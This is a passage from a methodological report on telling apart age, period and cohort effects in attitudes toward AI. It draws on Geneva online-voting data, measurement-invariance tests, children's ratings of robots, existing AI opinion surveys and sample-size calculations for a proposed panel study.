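These differences are weak evidence for the theory, because the internet generation was also the youngest. If use declined slightly with each year of age, any two broad age groups would differ, wherever researchers drew the line. Other tests share this weakness. Researchers who surveyed 10,527 internet users in seven countries, starting in 2016, assigned people aged 78 and older to the mechanical generation, those aged 68 to 77 to the household generation, and those aged 60 to 67 to the generation of technology spread. At any one date, each of these generations is also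 an age group, so comparing them can't separate the effects of generation and age. The survey also left out everyone who was offline, who may have been the most affected by growing up without computers.

A stricter test would look for a jump in use at the boundary between two generations and check whether it stays with the same birth years. If use differed sharply between 30- and 31-year-olds in 2004, the theory predicts a similar jump between 35- and 36-year-olds in 2009. If the cause were a life stage, the jump would still be between 30- and 31-year-olds.

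### Online voting in Geneva

The richest data come from the Swiss canton of Geneva, which ran online voting trials from 2004 to 2019. In *Who are the internet voters?*, Lablih and Sciarini (2025) analysed a sample of 20,000 people, using official records of whether and how each person voted, linked across 46 ballots. About 16% of the votes were cast online and most of the rest by post.

Lablih and Sciarini found that people born between the mid-1960s and mid-1980s voted online most, ahead of those born in the 1990s, who had grown up with the internet. Within the middle cohorts, online voting fell steeply over time. The researchers had expected people born later to vote online more, and everyone to do so more as they got older and became used to it, but neither prediction held up well. The table shows the model's estimates of how likely a voter was to vote online for two of the comparisons.

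| Group | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Change per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1969 | 32% at age 35, in 2004 | 11% at age 50, in 2019 | −1.4 points | *α* + *π* |
| Aged 30 | 34% if born in 1975 | 14% if born in 1987 | −1.7 points | *π* + *γ* |

To separate the effects, Lablih and Sciarini explicitly assumed that there was no steady period trend, reasoning that long-run change usually works through people's formative years. If *π* is zero, as they assumed, each year of ageing lowered online voting by 1.4 points in this comparison, and each later birth year lowered it by 1.7 points.

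However, a period effect could explain almost all of the decline. If ageing made no difference, the same figures give a period slope of −1.4 and a cohort slope of only −0.3. Lablih and Sciarini explain the decline by the novelty wearing off and people becoming more worried about security, neither of which has much to do with getting older. The online share of all votes stayed close to 16% from 2009 on, so the decline cannot have been equally strong at every age, but it could have been concentrated among younger voters. The earliest estimates also rest on few ballots, because Geneva suspended its trials from 2005 to 2008.

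Another difficulty is that in 2016 Geneva began requiring people to register before they could vote online. The records did not show who had registered, so Lablih and Sciarini had to treat everyone as able to vote online. To check whether this had caused the apparent age effect, they added a variable marking ballots after September 2016. The age coefficient remained negative, moving from −1.182 to −1.735. The birth-year coefficient dropped from 0.608 to 0.038 and was no longer significant.

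The two coefficients fell by almost the same amount, 0.55 and 0.57. The new variable let the model include some upward period change, so by the arithmetic of *v* the age and cohort slopes both had to fall. Leaving out the later ballots also removed the birth-year effect. These coefficients describe voters of about average age and birth year, and in both checks different cohorts still followed different paths as they aged. But the average cohort slope depended almost entirely on how the model handled events.

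### How far the comparison with AI goes

The history of the internet is a reasonable guide to who will use chatbots. Middle-aged people who use them now will probably keep using them in retirement, though some may stop in very old age because of illness. If work is an important way people learn new technology, the main divide between cohorts may fall between people who retired before chatbots arrived and those who did not. People born in 1957 turned 65 in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so that divide would be far from the boundary of Generation Z.

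Internet use is a poor guide to attitudes. In the 2022 English data, 25% of regular internet users aged 80 and older gave distrust as a reason for not using it more, compared with 12% of those aged 50 to 64. Among people who rarely or never went online, the younger group cited distrust more often, at 40% compared with 22%. Knowles and colleagues expect the pattern for AI to be complicated, partly because the internet is now familiar and fairly uncontroversial.

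Young American adults are the heaviest users of chatbots, yet their concern about AI has risen sharply since 2024. The older findings on comfort with computers were about people's own use of the machines, so they don't contradict this rise. A 22-year-old can be at ease with a chatbot and still expect it to take the job she wants. None of these studies of computers and the internet measured what people thought the technology would do to society, so they provide no precedent for young people turning against a technology they use more than anyone else. The European surveys about robots come closer to measuring this, but in those too, older people were slightly less favourable.

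Online voting in Geneva may be the most useful comparison, because the youngest voters were not the most enthusiastic about it and early enthusiasm faded. It also shows why it is risky to assume that there is no steady period trend. In the Pew figures, that assumption produced an implausibly large age effect.

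## When AI itself changes between surveys

The meaning of "AI" changed between 2021 and 2026, whereas voting online in Geneva meant much the same thing in 2019 as in 2004. Someone asked about AI in 2021 may have pictured a robot, or the software that recommends films. By 2026 many people pictured a chatbot, or an agent that carries out tasks by itself. Answers to an identically worded question can therefore change even if nobody has changed their mind about robots, recommendations or chatbots.

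### What people have in mind

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked Americans for the first time which technology they think of first when they think of AI. According to its report *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos, 6% generative AI or large language models (the technology behind chatbots), 4% the internet or technology in general, and 3% search engines. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so most of the 29% would probably have given a different answer then. Kelley, Moessner and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries for *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), and "futuristic" was one of four main themes in how people felt about AI. By 2026, 36% of American adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a day.

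A change in what people picture when they think of AI can move a national figure much as cohort turnover does. Suppose 65% of people who picture robots are more concerned than excited, compared with 50% of those who picture chatbots. If a fifth of the population switches from picturing robots to picturing chatbots, the share who are more concerned than excited falls by 0.20 × 15 = 3 percentage points, even though nobody's opinion of either technology has changed.

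The same arithmetic can be applied to the 15-point rise in American concern since 2021. Chatbots, images and videos, and generative AI add up to 42% of first answers. Even if all of those people had pictured something else in 2021, and nothing else had changed, the new picture would have to raise their concern by 15/0.42 ≈ 36 points to account for the whole rise. In June 2026 the most and least concerned age groups were only 12 points apart. The change in meaning may well have contributed to the rise, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The estimate is rough because a person who thinks of robots in both years may picture a much more capable robot the second time.

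How people picture AI also changed after ChatGPT's release, and it differs by age. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the phrase "AI is like", and collected 11,790 usable metaphors between May 2023 and August 2024. They scored each metaphor for human-likeness by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of "AI". On this measure, a teacher scores high and a library scores low. Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%. Pew's figure for national concern barely moved between August 2023 and August 2024, so the way people picture AI can change while the share who are concerned stays about the same.

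Older participants were more likely to describe AI in human terms. They also trusted it more, whereas older Americans were the most concerned about AI in Pew's surveys of those years. Trust and concern are different attitudes, but the participants may also differ from Pew's. Cheng and colleagues recruited theirs from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 70-year-olds who use it are probably unusually comfortable with technology.

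### Measurement invariance

Researchers want a question or scale to measure the same thing in the same way across ages and dates, a property called *measurement invariance*. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) gives an example from research on childhood depression. A 19-year-old man who cries easily is more likely to be depressed than a 6-year-old girl who does. If researchers followed children to adulthood using the item "the child cries easily", they might mistake a decline in crying for a decline in depression.

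The usual model of an answer is:

**expected answer = intercept + loading × attitude**

The *loading* is how much the answer changes with the attitude, and the *intercept* is the answer expected from someone whose attitude is zero. Researchers test for invariance in increasingly strict steps.

| Level | What must be the same in every group | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong together | Speaking of the same attitude in each group |
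| Metric | Loadings | Comparing how strongly the attitude goes with other things |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Comparing averages |

A fourth level, strict invariance, also requires equal amounts of random error. Comparing the average attitudes of young and old requires scalar invariance.

Suppose people rate from 0 to 10 how far they agree that AI makes them uneasy. Younger and older respondents are equally concerned, at 5 out of 10, and the loading is 0.8 for both. Younger people picture a homework helper and have an intercept of 1. Older people picture a film robot, which adds a point of unease whatever they think of AI in general, so their intercept is 2:

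- **Younger:** 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5
- **Older:** 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6

The survey shows a one-point gap between people 50 years apart in age, which looks like an age effect of 0.02 points a year. If the older group later starts to picture chatbots too, its intercept will drop to 1 and the gap will vanish, which would look as though some event had reassured only older people.

Testing for invariance requires several items, because researchers can't tell from one item whether the intercept or the attitude differs. Pew's concern question is a single item, so nobody can test it this way. Even on a long scale, the test detects only items that shift relative to one another. If every item had a loading of 0.8 and older people's answers to each were a point higher for reasons unrelated to concern, the model would overestimate their concern by 1.25 points (1/0.8) and the test would not detect the shift.

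### Tests of AI attitude scales

In *Measuring public opinion towards artificial intelligence*, Novotny, Weber and colleagues (2025) developed a six-item scale of general attitudes toward AI and tested it on internet panels of 1,001 people in Germany and 3,091 in the United States. They found no meaningful *differential item functioning*, which occurs when people with the same overall attitude but from different groups answer an item differently. This is encouraging for comparing groups at one date, but it cannot show that the items will keep their meaning as AI changes.

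*An economical measure of attitudes towards artificial intelligence* (Gnambs, Stein and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on age. In May 2024, 1,083 German adults read a definition of AI and rated nine statements about its use in work, healthcare and education from 0 to 4. Loadings hardly varied with age, but three of the nine intercepts varied significantly, each falling by 0.07 points for every ten years of age. Gnambs and colleagues judged these shifts negligible, which is fair for people ten years apart. Between the ages of 25 and 75, however, the shift adds up to 0.35 points. For the item on beliefs about AI at work, that is about 0.4 standard deviations, which is small rather than negligible by their own thresholds.

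Answers to one education item instead became slightly more favourable with age, by 0.04 points per decade, though this could be due to chance. At face value, a 75-year-old could be anywhere from 0.35 points less favourable to 0.2 points more favourable than a 25-year-old, depending on which item a survey used. Older respondents were also more likely to give nearly the same answer to every item.

Tests across dates are rarer. In *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide* (2026), Oksanen, Osma and colleagues surveyed 2,109 Finnish workers in August and September 2024, and 1,680 of them again between February and April 2025. Their five-item scale passed even the strict test over time. But it measures confidence in learning to use "new AI technologies", not attitudes toward AI, and the newest technologies of 2025 were not those of 2024. The scale could pass anyway because all five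 items contain that phrase. A change in its meaning would probably shift the answers to all five together, which the test can miss.

People's answers can depend on which use of AI they have in mind. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) compared answers about three areas in which AI is used. The loadings were close enough to treat as equal, but the intercepts were not, and the model fitted acceptably only after the researchers let two intercepts differ. If the use of AI that people think of first changes between surveys, the intercepts could shift in the same way.

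Other validation studies make different comparisons. For example, *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2026) checked a Chinese scale across genders and academic disciplines in 920 undergraduates. None of these studies compared answers from before and after ChatGPT's release. Giving the 2020 threat scale to a new sample would come close to that comparison.

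### Age at first use and time since first use

Besides age, date and birth year, attitudes may depend on how old people were when they first met chatbots and how long ago that was. The theory of technology generations is largely a claim about age at first exposure. If nearly everyone met chatbots in about 2023, then:

**age at first exposure = 2023 − birth year**

**years since first exposure = survey year − 2023**

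If everyone is first exposed to AI in the same year, age at first exposure and time since first exposure add no information beyond birth cohort and survey date. For example, if that year is 2023, people who were 10 at first exposure are the cohort born in 2013, and time since first exposure is the survey year minus 2023.

In practice, people started using AI at different times. Pew's figures on chatbot use imply that about a third of American users in 2026 had started within the previous two years, if we ignore people who stopped. People born in the same year can therefore have started at different ages, so cohort alone does not determine age at first use.

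It does not separate everything, though. Take two people born in 1990 and surveyed in 2026, one of whom started in 2023 at 33 and the other in 2025 at 35. They match on age, date and cohort. But the late starter was two years older at first use and also has two years less experience. Write *ε* for the change in attitude with each extra year of age at first use, and *τ* for the change with each year since then. The difference between them is:

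**late starter − early starter = 2(*ε* − *τ*)**

A person's age equals their age at first use plus the years since then, so varied starting dates let researchers estimate *ε* − *τ*, but not either slope alone.

People also choose when to start using AI, which may bias even that estimate. Enthusiasts probably start early, while some late starters begin only because an employer insists. If early starters were already 10 points less concerned before they first used a chatbot, those 10 points would look like an effect of starting early. People who never start have no age at first use. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports that most non-users are 50 or older. Leaving them out would mean comparing typical young people with unusually keen older ones.

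A *staggered introduction* would reduce the problem. Suppose an education authority introduces a chatbot to its schools in random order over three years. Children born in the same year will then start using it at different ages for reasons unrelated to their enthusiasm, as long as few have used one at home.

Countries that adopt chatbots at different dates offer a similar comparison. If chatbots spread in one country in 2023 and in another in 2026, people born in 2010 first encountered them at 13 in the first country and at 16 in the second. But a country may adopt late because its people are poorer or its government is wary, and either could affect attitudes directly. Researchers would need surveys from before chatbots spread in each country, so that they could compare changes in attitudes instead of levels. They would also need questions that measure attitudes the same way in both countries.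 Oksanen and colleagues' scale reached scalar invariance across 12 countries, so this is achievable for at least some questions about AI.

### The novelty effect

A child's view of a robot can change within weeks of meeting it. Kühne, Peter and colleagues (2024) measured this in 342 Dutch children aged 8 and 9, who received a small toy robot called Cozmo at home in 2019. The children rated four statements, such as "Cozmo can be happy and angry", from 1 to 5. They did this after watching a 26-second video, again after playing with Cozmo for half an hour, and then four more times about two weeks apart. The reliability figures measure how consistently children answered the four statements, with 1 as the maximum.

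| When the children answered | Average rating | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| After the video | 2.88 | 0.68 |
| After the first half hour of play | 3.42 | 0.57 |
| About 2 weeks later | 3.43 | 0.56 |
| About 4 weeks later | 3.28 | 0.72 |
| About 6 weeks later | 3.24 | 0.76 |
| About 8 weeks later | 3.22 | 0.75 |

Average ratings jumped after the first meeting, held for two weeks and then slipped, which fits a *novelty effect*, a temporary reaction to something new. In a group of 76 children who started out sceptical, ratings rose and then fell back to where they had begun. Ratings from the other 266 children stayed well above their starting level.

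Growing older cannot explain these changes, because even the steepest age trend in Reinecke's experiments would amount to less than 0.1 points in two months. Repeated questioning may have contributed, since there was no comparison group without a robot. Few children missed any wave, so dropout probably doesn't explain the changes.

Researchers can easily mistake novelty for an age effect. If 8-year-olds who had just received a robot averaged 3.42 in a survey, and 10-year-olds who had had one for two months averaged 3.22, scores would appear to fall by 0.1 points per year of age, even if age made no difference. In Kahn's experiment, children judged Robovie after about 15 minutes with it, when novelty was probably near its peak.

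Kühne and colleagues also suggest that children's standard of judgement may change. At first a face and some simple social behaviour may be enough to make a robot seem human, but later a child may expect it to remember earlier games. The low reliability in the early weeks suggests that many children had not yet made up their minds. For both reasons, the four statements may not have measured quite the same thing throughout.

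First exposure is also hard to date. Children who had seen real robots more often on television, online or in print were more likely to be in the group with high ratings. The odds were 1.72 times as high for each additional point on a five-point exposure scale. These children had begun to form ideas about robots before Cozmo arrived, and people who have never used a chatbot may likewise form ideas about AI from news coverage.

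The shape of the curve can help separate *ε* from *τ*. Ratings changed little after the first month. If the effect of experience levels off, researchers can wait until it has, treat *τ* as zero, and interpret the remaining difference between early and late starters as an effect of age at first use. Nobody knows how long that would take for chatbots. Participants in Suh's study were still becoming more dependent on AI after 14 months, and each major new model may bring back some of the novelty.

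### Better questions

One remedy is to ask about the same fixed system in every survey. In 2036, researchers can show new groups of children the same pictures from Reinecke's experiments and the same 26-second video of Cozmo. For adults, they could use a written description of, for example, a program that answers typed questions and sometimes makes mistakes. However, views of a fixed system can still change because of what came after it, so a chatbot that impressed people in 2023 may seem quaint in 2036.

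Definitions do less than fixed examples to keep a question's meaning constant between surveys. In the AIMS survey on digital minds, researchers showed definitions of terms such as "robots/AIs" on every page that used them. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) acknowledges that people will still interpret other terms differently as public discussion changes, and treats this as part of the opinion it aims to measure. That is reasonable for tracking how the public feels about AI as it currently exists, but isolating the effect of growing older requires people to be judging the same thing in each survey.

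Asking about specific uses of AI, instead of AI in general, is a good compromise. A British survey did this in late 2022, and ChatGPT came out two weeks after interviewing began (Alan Turing Institute, 2023). By the next survey, the perceived benefits of most of the technologies were stable but concern had risen (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025). According to the research organisation NatCen, it rose for five of the six technologies that both surveys covered. The later survey's list included driverless cars, facial recognition in policing and the assessment of cancer risk. A shift in the meaning of "AI" toward chatbots cannot directly explain growing concern about uses like these, so this is better evidence of a real change in attitudes than a general question could provide. General unease about AI may still have affected the answers, and the technologies themselves may have changed.

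Gnambs and colleagues object that lists of uses go out of date, because new products keep arriving and nobody can tell which will last. They prefer to ask about broad areas such as healthcare. These areas stay relevant longer, but respondents again have to imagine for themselves what AI does there. A survey could include both kinds of question, with a few named uses as a fixed reference for the trend.

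Researchers can measure the effect of wording by giving random halves of a sample different versions of a question. In two experiments, *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) tested whether the term used for an automated decision system changes how people judge it. To study age, researchers could ask half of each age group about "AI" and half about "chatbots such as ChatGPT". If the age gap differed between the two versions, part of it would depend on what people picture when they read the term.

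Comparing the age gap under two wordings takes a large sample. With as many respondents as Pew had in June 2026, the margin of error would be about 9 points for the gap between the oldest and youngest groups under each wording, and about 12 points for the difference between the two gaps. Asking everyone a baseline question first would improve precision. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses this design, recording people's views before and after they read a randomly chosen packet about AI. However, an experiment run in 2026 can't measure what the term "AI" brought to mind for people in 2021.

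When a survey's wording has to change, researchers can run the old and new versions side by side for at least one round. For example, the share of Americans who told Pew they had heard or read a lot about AI rose 7 points a year, from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025. In 2026 Pew removed a short introduction to the question, and the figure was 48%. Awareness may have levelled off, or the new wording may have hidden a further rise. If Pew had given each version to a random half of the 2026 sample, the difference between the results would have shown which. Researchers should compare the versions separately for each age group, because an introduction may have more effect on people who are unsure what AI is.

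Repeating Pew's question about what comes to mind would be cheaper than any of these experiments. If researchers asked it alongside the concern question in every survey, they could compare older and younger people who picture the same thing and see how much of a change in concern came from people picturing something new.

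## Existing surveys of AI attitudes and what they would need

Several organisations have asked the public about AI or robots more than once, or have started a series they could continue. The comparisons researchers can make depend on who takes part, how often, and how much the organisations reveal about each person's age.

Besides Pew's surveys and the Eurobarometer questions about robots, several national surveys track attitudes toward AI. In Germany, the Meinungsmonitor Künstliche Intelligenz (MeMo:KI) at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf has followed opinion since 2020. Its *Opinion Monitor Artificial Intelligence 3.0* describes representative surveys of about 1,600 people every six months. In the Netherlands, the research consortium AlgoSoc runs a panel of people aged 16 and older, which was expected to continue until 2027, according to its *Mind the A(I)ge gap* (2024). In the UK,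 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs a tracker, and its *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) reports the fourth survey.

The AIMS survey, run by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, measures how people regard AI morally and socially. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the third main AIMS survey. The World Values Survey, a long-running international study, now includes a question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity, and *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analyses the answers from 24 countries. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) covers Americans aged 14 to 29.

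| Survey | AI or robot questions so far | Ages | Sample | Same questions? | Same people? | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (US) | Six surveys, 2021 to 2026 | 18+ | Random, from a standing panel | Yes, since 2022 | Many, but not all | Individual answers, age in four bands |
| AIMS (US) | 2021, 2023, 2024 | 18+ | Online panels, matched to the census | Yes, nearly all | No | Individual answers |
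| MeMo:KI (Germany) | Every six months, from 2020 | General population | Representative, about 1,600 | A core, plus changing topics | No | Dashboard of results |
| AlgoSoc (Netherlands) | From 2024, planned to 2027 | 16+ | Representative panel | Yes | Yes | Dashboard by age group |
| DSIT tracker (UK) | Four surveys, 2021 to 2024 | 18+ | Online, plus about 200 by telephone | Mostly | No | Tables of results |
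| Eurobarometer (EU) | 2012, 2014, 2017 | 15+ | Face to face, new sample each time | Yes | No | Individual answers, exact age |
| World Values Survey | One round, begun in 2024 and 2025 | 18+ | National samples in 24 countries | No repeat yet | No | Individual answers, exact age |
| Gallup Gen Z (US) | Yearly, with AI trends from 2025 | 14–29 | Random panel, minors through parents | Several | Not followed individually | Published percentages |

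### What each survey can answer now and by 2036

Pew comes closest to having the data researchers need. Its public files include an identifier for each respondent, and Pew Research Center's *Codebook and Instructions for Working with American Trends Panel Data* (2018) explains that researchers can use it to link one person's answers across surveys. But the files give age only in four bands, and Pew Research Center (2025) notes that it withholds year of birth to protect panel members' identities. An outside researcher can find people who were excited about AI in 2022 and concerned in 2024, but can't tell whether they were 19 or 29.

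This will still be a problem in 2036, when most of the young adults of 2026 will be grouped with people in their forties in the 30-to-49 band. The public files will then be of little use for choosing between the life-stage and generational explanations. Pew already asks its members for their date of birth, so it could solve this without new interviews by adding five-year birth groups to the files or publishing results by birth year. Researchers linking several surveys would also need new weights, because most of Pew's weights are designed for a single survey.

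MeMo:KI is better suited to dating a period effect, because it surveys Germans twice a year and started almost three years before ChatGPT came out. It can also follow birth cohorts, and by 2036 someone who was 20 at the start will be 36. However, the project has had three funders since 2020, and the current one, the federal labour ministry, supports a focus on AI at work. A ten-year trend would depend on keeping the general questions through further changes of funder and focus.

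The British tracker has two surveys from before ChatGPT and two from after it, the last in the summer of 2024. Each surveyed more than 4,200 people online. DSIT's contractors also interview by telephone about 200 people with very little digital engagement, whom an online survey would miss. In November 2025 DSIT began a separate Public Engagement Survey, which runs continuously and invites people aged 16 and older to answer online or on paper. DSIT plans to add comparisons over time once it has results from later years.

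If the department moved its AI questions to the new survey without first running both surveys in parallel, the change of method could look like a period effect. The AIMS survey shows how large such an error can be. In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 1,099 people from their usual panels and 1,510 from the recruitment website Prolific. Both samples closely matched the census on age and sex, yet their answers differed significantly on 82% of the items.

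In 2024, support for banning sentient AI (AI that can have feelings) was 66% in the usual AIMS sample and 57% on Prolific. The two earlier surveys found 58% and then 62%. If the institute had switched to Prolific in 2024, a 4-point rise would have looked like a 5-point fall. Adjusting for age, income, politics and experience with AI did not reliably explain the differences, so weighting could not have corrected the series. With its usual recruitment, AIMS can show how moral views of AI change among people of a given age. But its 2024 sample included only about 300 people under 35, too few to compare narrow birth cohorts.

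So far, researchers can use the World Values Survey only to compare people of different ages at about the same date, though they can do this in 24 countries. Fieldwork began in 2024 in 16 of them and in 2025 in the other eight, so a difference between the two years could equally be a difference between countries. Another round would let researchers follow cohorts in countries where AI spread at different times. They would need to track who gives an opinion, because 4,730 of the 40,960 respondents had not heard of AI. Among the 33,803 who judged it good or bad, 57% chose good. Even if none of them changed their minds, that figure would fall to 55% in the next round if everyone who had not heard of AI also gave a judgement and 40% of them chose good.

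AlgoSoc can already measure change in the same people, so it could test the two explanations its article gives for the age gap in generative AI use. About 26% of those aged 16 to 24 had never tried generative AI tools, compared with 74% of people 25 and older. Claes de Vreese, one of the project's directors, gave a cohort explanation, that this generation has never known life without the internet. The article also suggested a life-stage explanation, that young people use AI for schoolwork. If schoolwork is the reason, use should drop among panel members who leave education by 2027, but not among those of the same age who are still studying. AlgoSoc would have to be extended to answer questions about 2036.

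A British tracker that started in 2026 could allow a similar comparison without a panel. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) presents its first results, from separate samples of the general public, young people, university students and employers. A student and a worker who are both 21 have the same age and birth year, so a difference between them must come from something else. It could come from their life stage, but people who go to university also differ in other ways from those who don't.

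Gallup's survey of people aged 14 to 29 appears to follow a cohort, since that age range in 2026 is roughly Generation Z. The share who said AI made them excited fell 14 points in a year, to 22%, and the share who said it made them angry rose 9 points, to 31%. Changes that fast suggest a period effect, but the survey includes no one over 29, so it is unknown whether the effect also reached older Americans.

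If Gallup keeps surveying the same birth years, its youngest respondents will turn 18 in 2030, and by 2036 the survey will cover ages 24 to 39. If it instead keeps the age range at 14 to 29, it can compare today's teenagers with those of 2036. Gallup could do both by keeping older members as it adds new teenagers.

### Missing years and missing children

Few surveys can show what people thought before ChatGPT. *What Does the Public Think About AI* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of studies from 2014 to 2023, and 52% of the surveys took place in 2022 and 2023. Only 17% of the publications provided their raw data. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies published since 2011, more than half of which appeared in 2023 or 2024.

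This makes the older surveys worth repeating. If the Eurobarometer asked its three general questions about robots again in 2027, the series would span 15 years, and people who were 20 at the start would be 35. An American survey from 2018 is another good candidate. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A* describes its sample of 2,000 adults, whose individual answers are public, and groups them by birth year. The 702 people born after 1980 were 18 to 37 in 2018 and will be 28 to 47 in 2028. A repeat that year could compare the group's answers with those it gave in 2018 and with those of the new 18-to-37-year-olds. The oldest group would be less useful, because it had only 176 people and a margin of error of more than 7 points.

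Data on children are even scarcer, and none of the surveys in the table includes anyone under 14. The experiments with robots, bears and rocks included children as young as four, but they measured beliefs about what a robot can feel, while surveys of adults measure concern about AI. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether children who think robots have feelings grow into adults who worry less about AI.

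Gallup also recruited its younger and older respondents differently. It reached 695 respondents aged 14 to 18 through parents who belong to its panel, while the other 877, aged 18 to 29, were panel members themselves. A difference between 17-year-olds and 20-year-olds could come from how they were recruited. Parents also influence the answers, since schoolchildren whose parents often use AI tend to use it often too.

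### How many people a survey needs

Suppose a survey questions 400 people in an age group one year and 400 the next, and about half of them are concerned about AI. The standard error of the change depends on the number of people, *n*, and on the correlation between the two sets of answers, *r*:

**standard error = √[2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − *r*) / *n*]**

With fresh samples, *r* is zero and the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. A real change must then be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 10 points, for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. If the same 400 people answer both times and *r* is 0.6, the standard error falls to 2.2 points and the detectable change to about 6. A correlation of 0.6 is realistic over a few months, since Annenberg's panel had a correlation of 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country, but it would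 probably be lower over several years.

The table gives the number of people needed in each group for 80% power.

| True difference | Fresh samples | Same people, *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 160 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 630 |
| 2.5 points | 6,270 | 2,510 |

Finding out whether young people changed more than old people is harder than measuring the change in either group, because the comparison combines the errors in both measurements. With 400 people in each age group, the two changes would have to differ by 14 points to be detected with fresh samples, or 9 points with a panel.

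The last row of the table applies to slow cohort trends. With a trend of 0.25 points per birth year, people born ten years apart differ by only 2.5 points. Detecting that difference would take more than 6,000 people from each cohort, even if the cohorts differed in no other way. A panel would not reduce that number, because the two cohorts consist of different people.

Real surveys need more respondents than these formulas suggest, because weighting a sample to match the population makes its estimates less precise. Judging by the published margins of error, the 569 adults under 30 in Pew's June 2026 survey gave about as much precision as a simple random sample of 435, and Gallup's 1,572 respondents gave about as much as one of 740. With a loss like Pew's, a survey would need about 520 respondents to match a simple random sample of 400. MeMo:KI's 1,600 respondents would make four age groups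 of 400, but any such loss would leave each group with the precision of a smaller sample.

### A survey designed for the question

A better survey would recruit new people every year and invite half of them to return. It could recruit 520 people a year in each of seven age groups (6–9, 10–13, 14–17, 18–29, 30–49, 50–64, and 65 and older), for a total of 3,640. The returning half would answer once a year for three more years.

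If 80% of the returning members stayed from each year to the next, every age group would have about 500 of them by the fourth year, alongside 520 newcomers. The newcomers and the returning members would then each give estimates about as precise as those for 400 people in the calculation above. Comparing the two would show how much dropout and repeated questioning affect the results, and four rounds would be enough for Kiley and Vaisey's test of whether changes last.

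The questionnaire would need to include:

- **Birth and first use:** Everyone would give their month and year of birth and say when they first used a chatbot. For panel members who started between two rounds, researchers would also have a record of what they thought of AI beforehand, which would show whether early users were already enthusiasts.
- **A fixed question:** Everyone aged 10 and older would answer Pew's question about concern and excitement in its wording since 2022, which would connect the new series to existing data.
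- **An updated question:** A random half would also answer a question that names the most familiar AI products of the year, because the meaning of "AI" keeps changing.
- **Questions that join children to adults:** People of all ages would rate what a robot, a toy bear and a rock can feel, using the same pictures. Those aged 10 to 17 would therefore answer both the children's questions and the adults'.

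Researchers would have to recruit children through their parents, as Gallup does. Children who turned 18 would stay in the panel, and comparing them with newly recruited 18-year-olds would show how much the recruitment method affects the results. Public files could give birth years in three-year groups, and researchers who sign a confidentiality agreement could get exact birth dates.

### Costs and trade-offs

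Recruitment would probably be the largest expense. Pew Research Center reports a 12% response rate to its recruitment surveys in the methodology for its June 2026 survey. At that rate, finding 2,080 new adults a year would mean writing to about 17,300 households, and more if young adults responded less often. Finding 1,560 children would require further letters to families. Pew pays its members $5 to $20 per survey, so about 7,200 interviews a year would cost between $36,000 and $144,000 in payments, plus the cost of staff, postage and interviewers.

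The panel would be good value. If a repeat interview cost a quarter as much as a new one, the returning members would add about 24% to the cost of interviewing. Spending the same money on more new respondents would reduce the standard errors of the fresh samples by only about 10%, and researchers would not be able to tell which individuals had changed.

Researchers would also have to choose between precision and timing. Most of the rise in American concern happened in less than eight months, and an annual survey could not date it closely. Interviewing half of each sample in spring and half in autumn would help at little extra cost, but with each half researchers could reliably detect only changes of about 14 points or more in an age group. The updated question has the same limitation, because only half of the respondents would answer it.

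Surveying the youngest children would be expensive because an interviewer would have to talk to each of them, in person or by video. Interviewing 6-to-9-year-olds only every third year would cost less and still show whether children of the same age differ from one cohort to another. However, the children who return would be 9 to 12 by their second interview, and more families would have dropped out by then.

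A cheaper alternative is to add questions to existing surveys. Dreksler and colleagues recommend this for the European Social Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, which regularly collect responses in many countries. With two or three fixed questions in these surveys, researchers would get large samples of adults. Children would still need a separate study, which would have to include some of the same questions.
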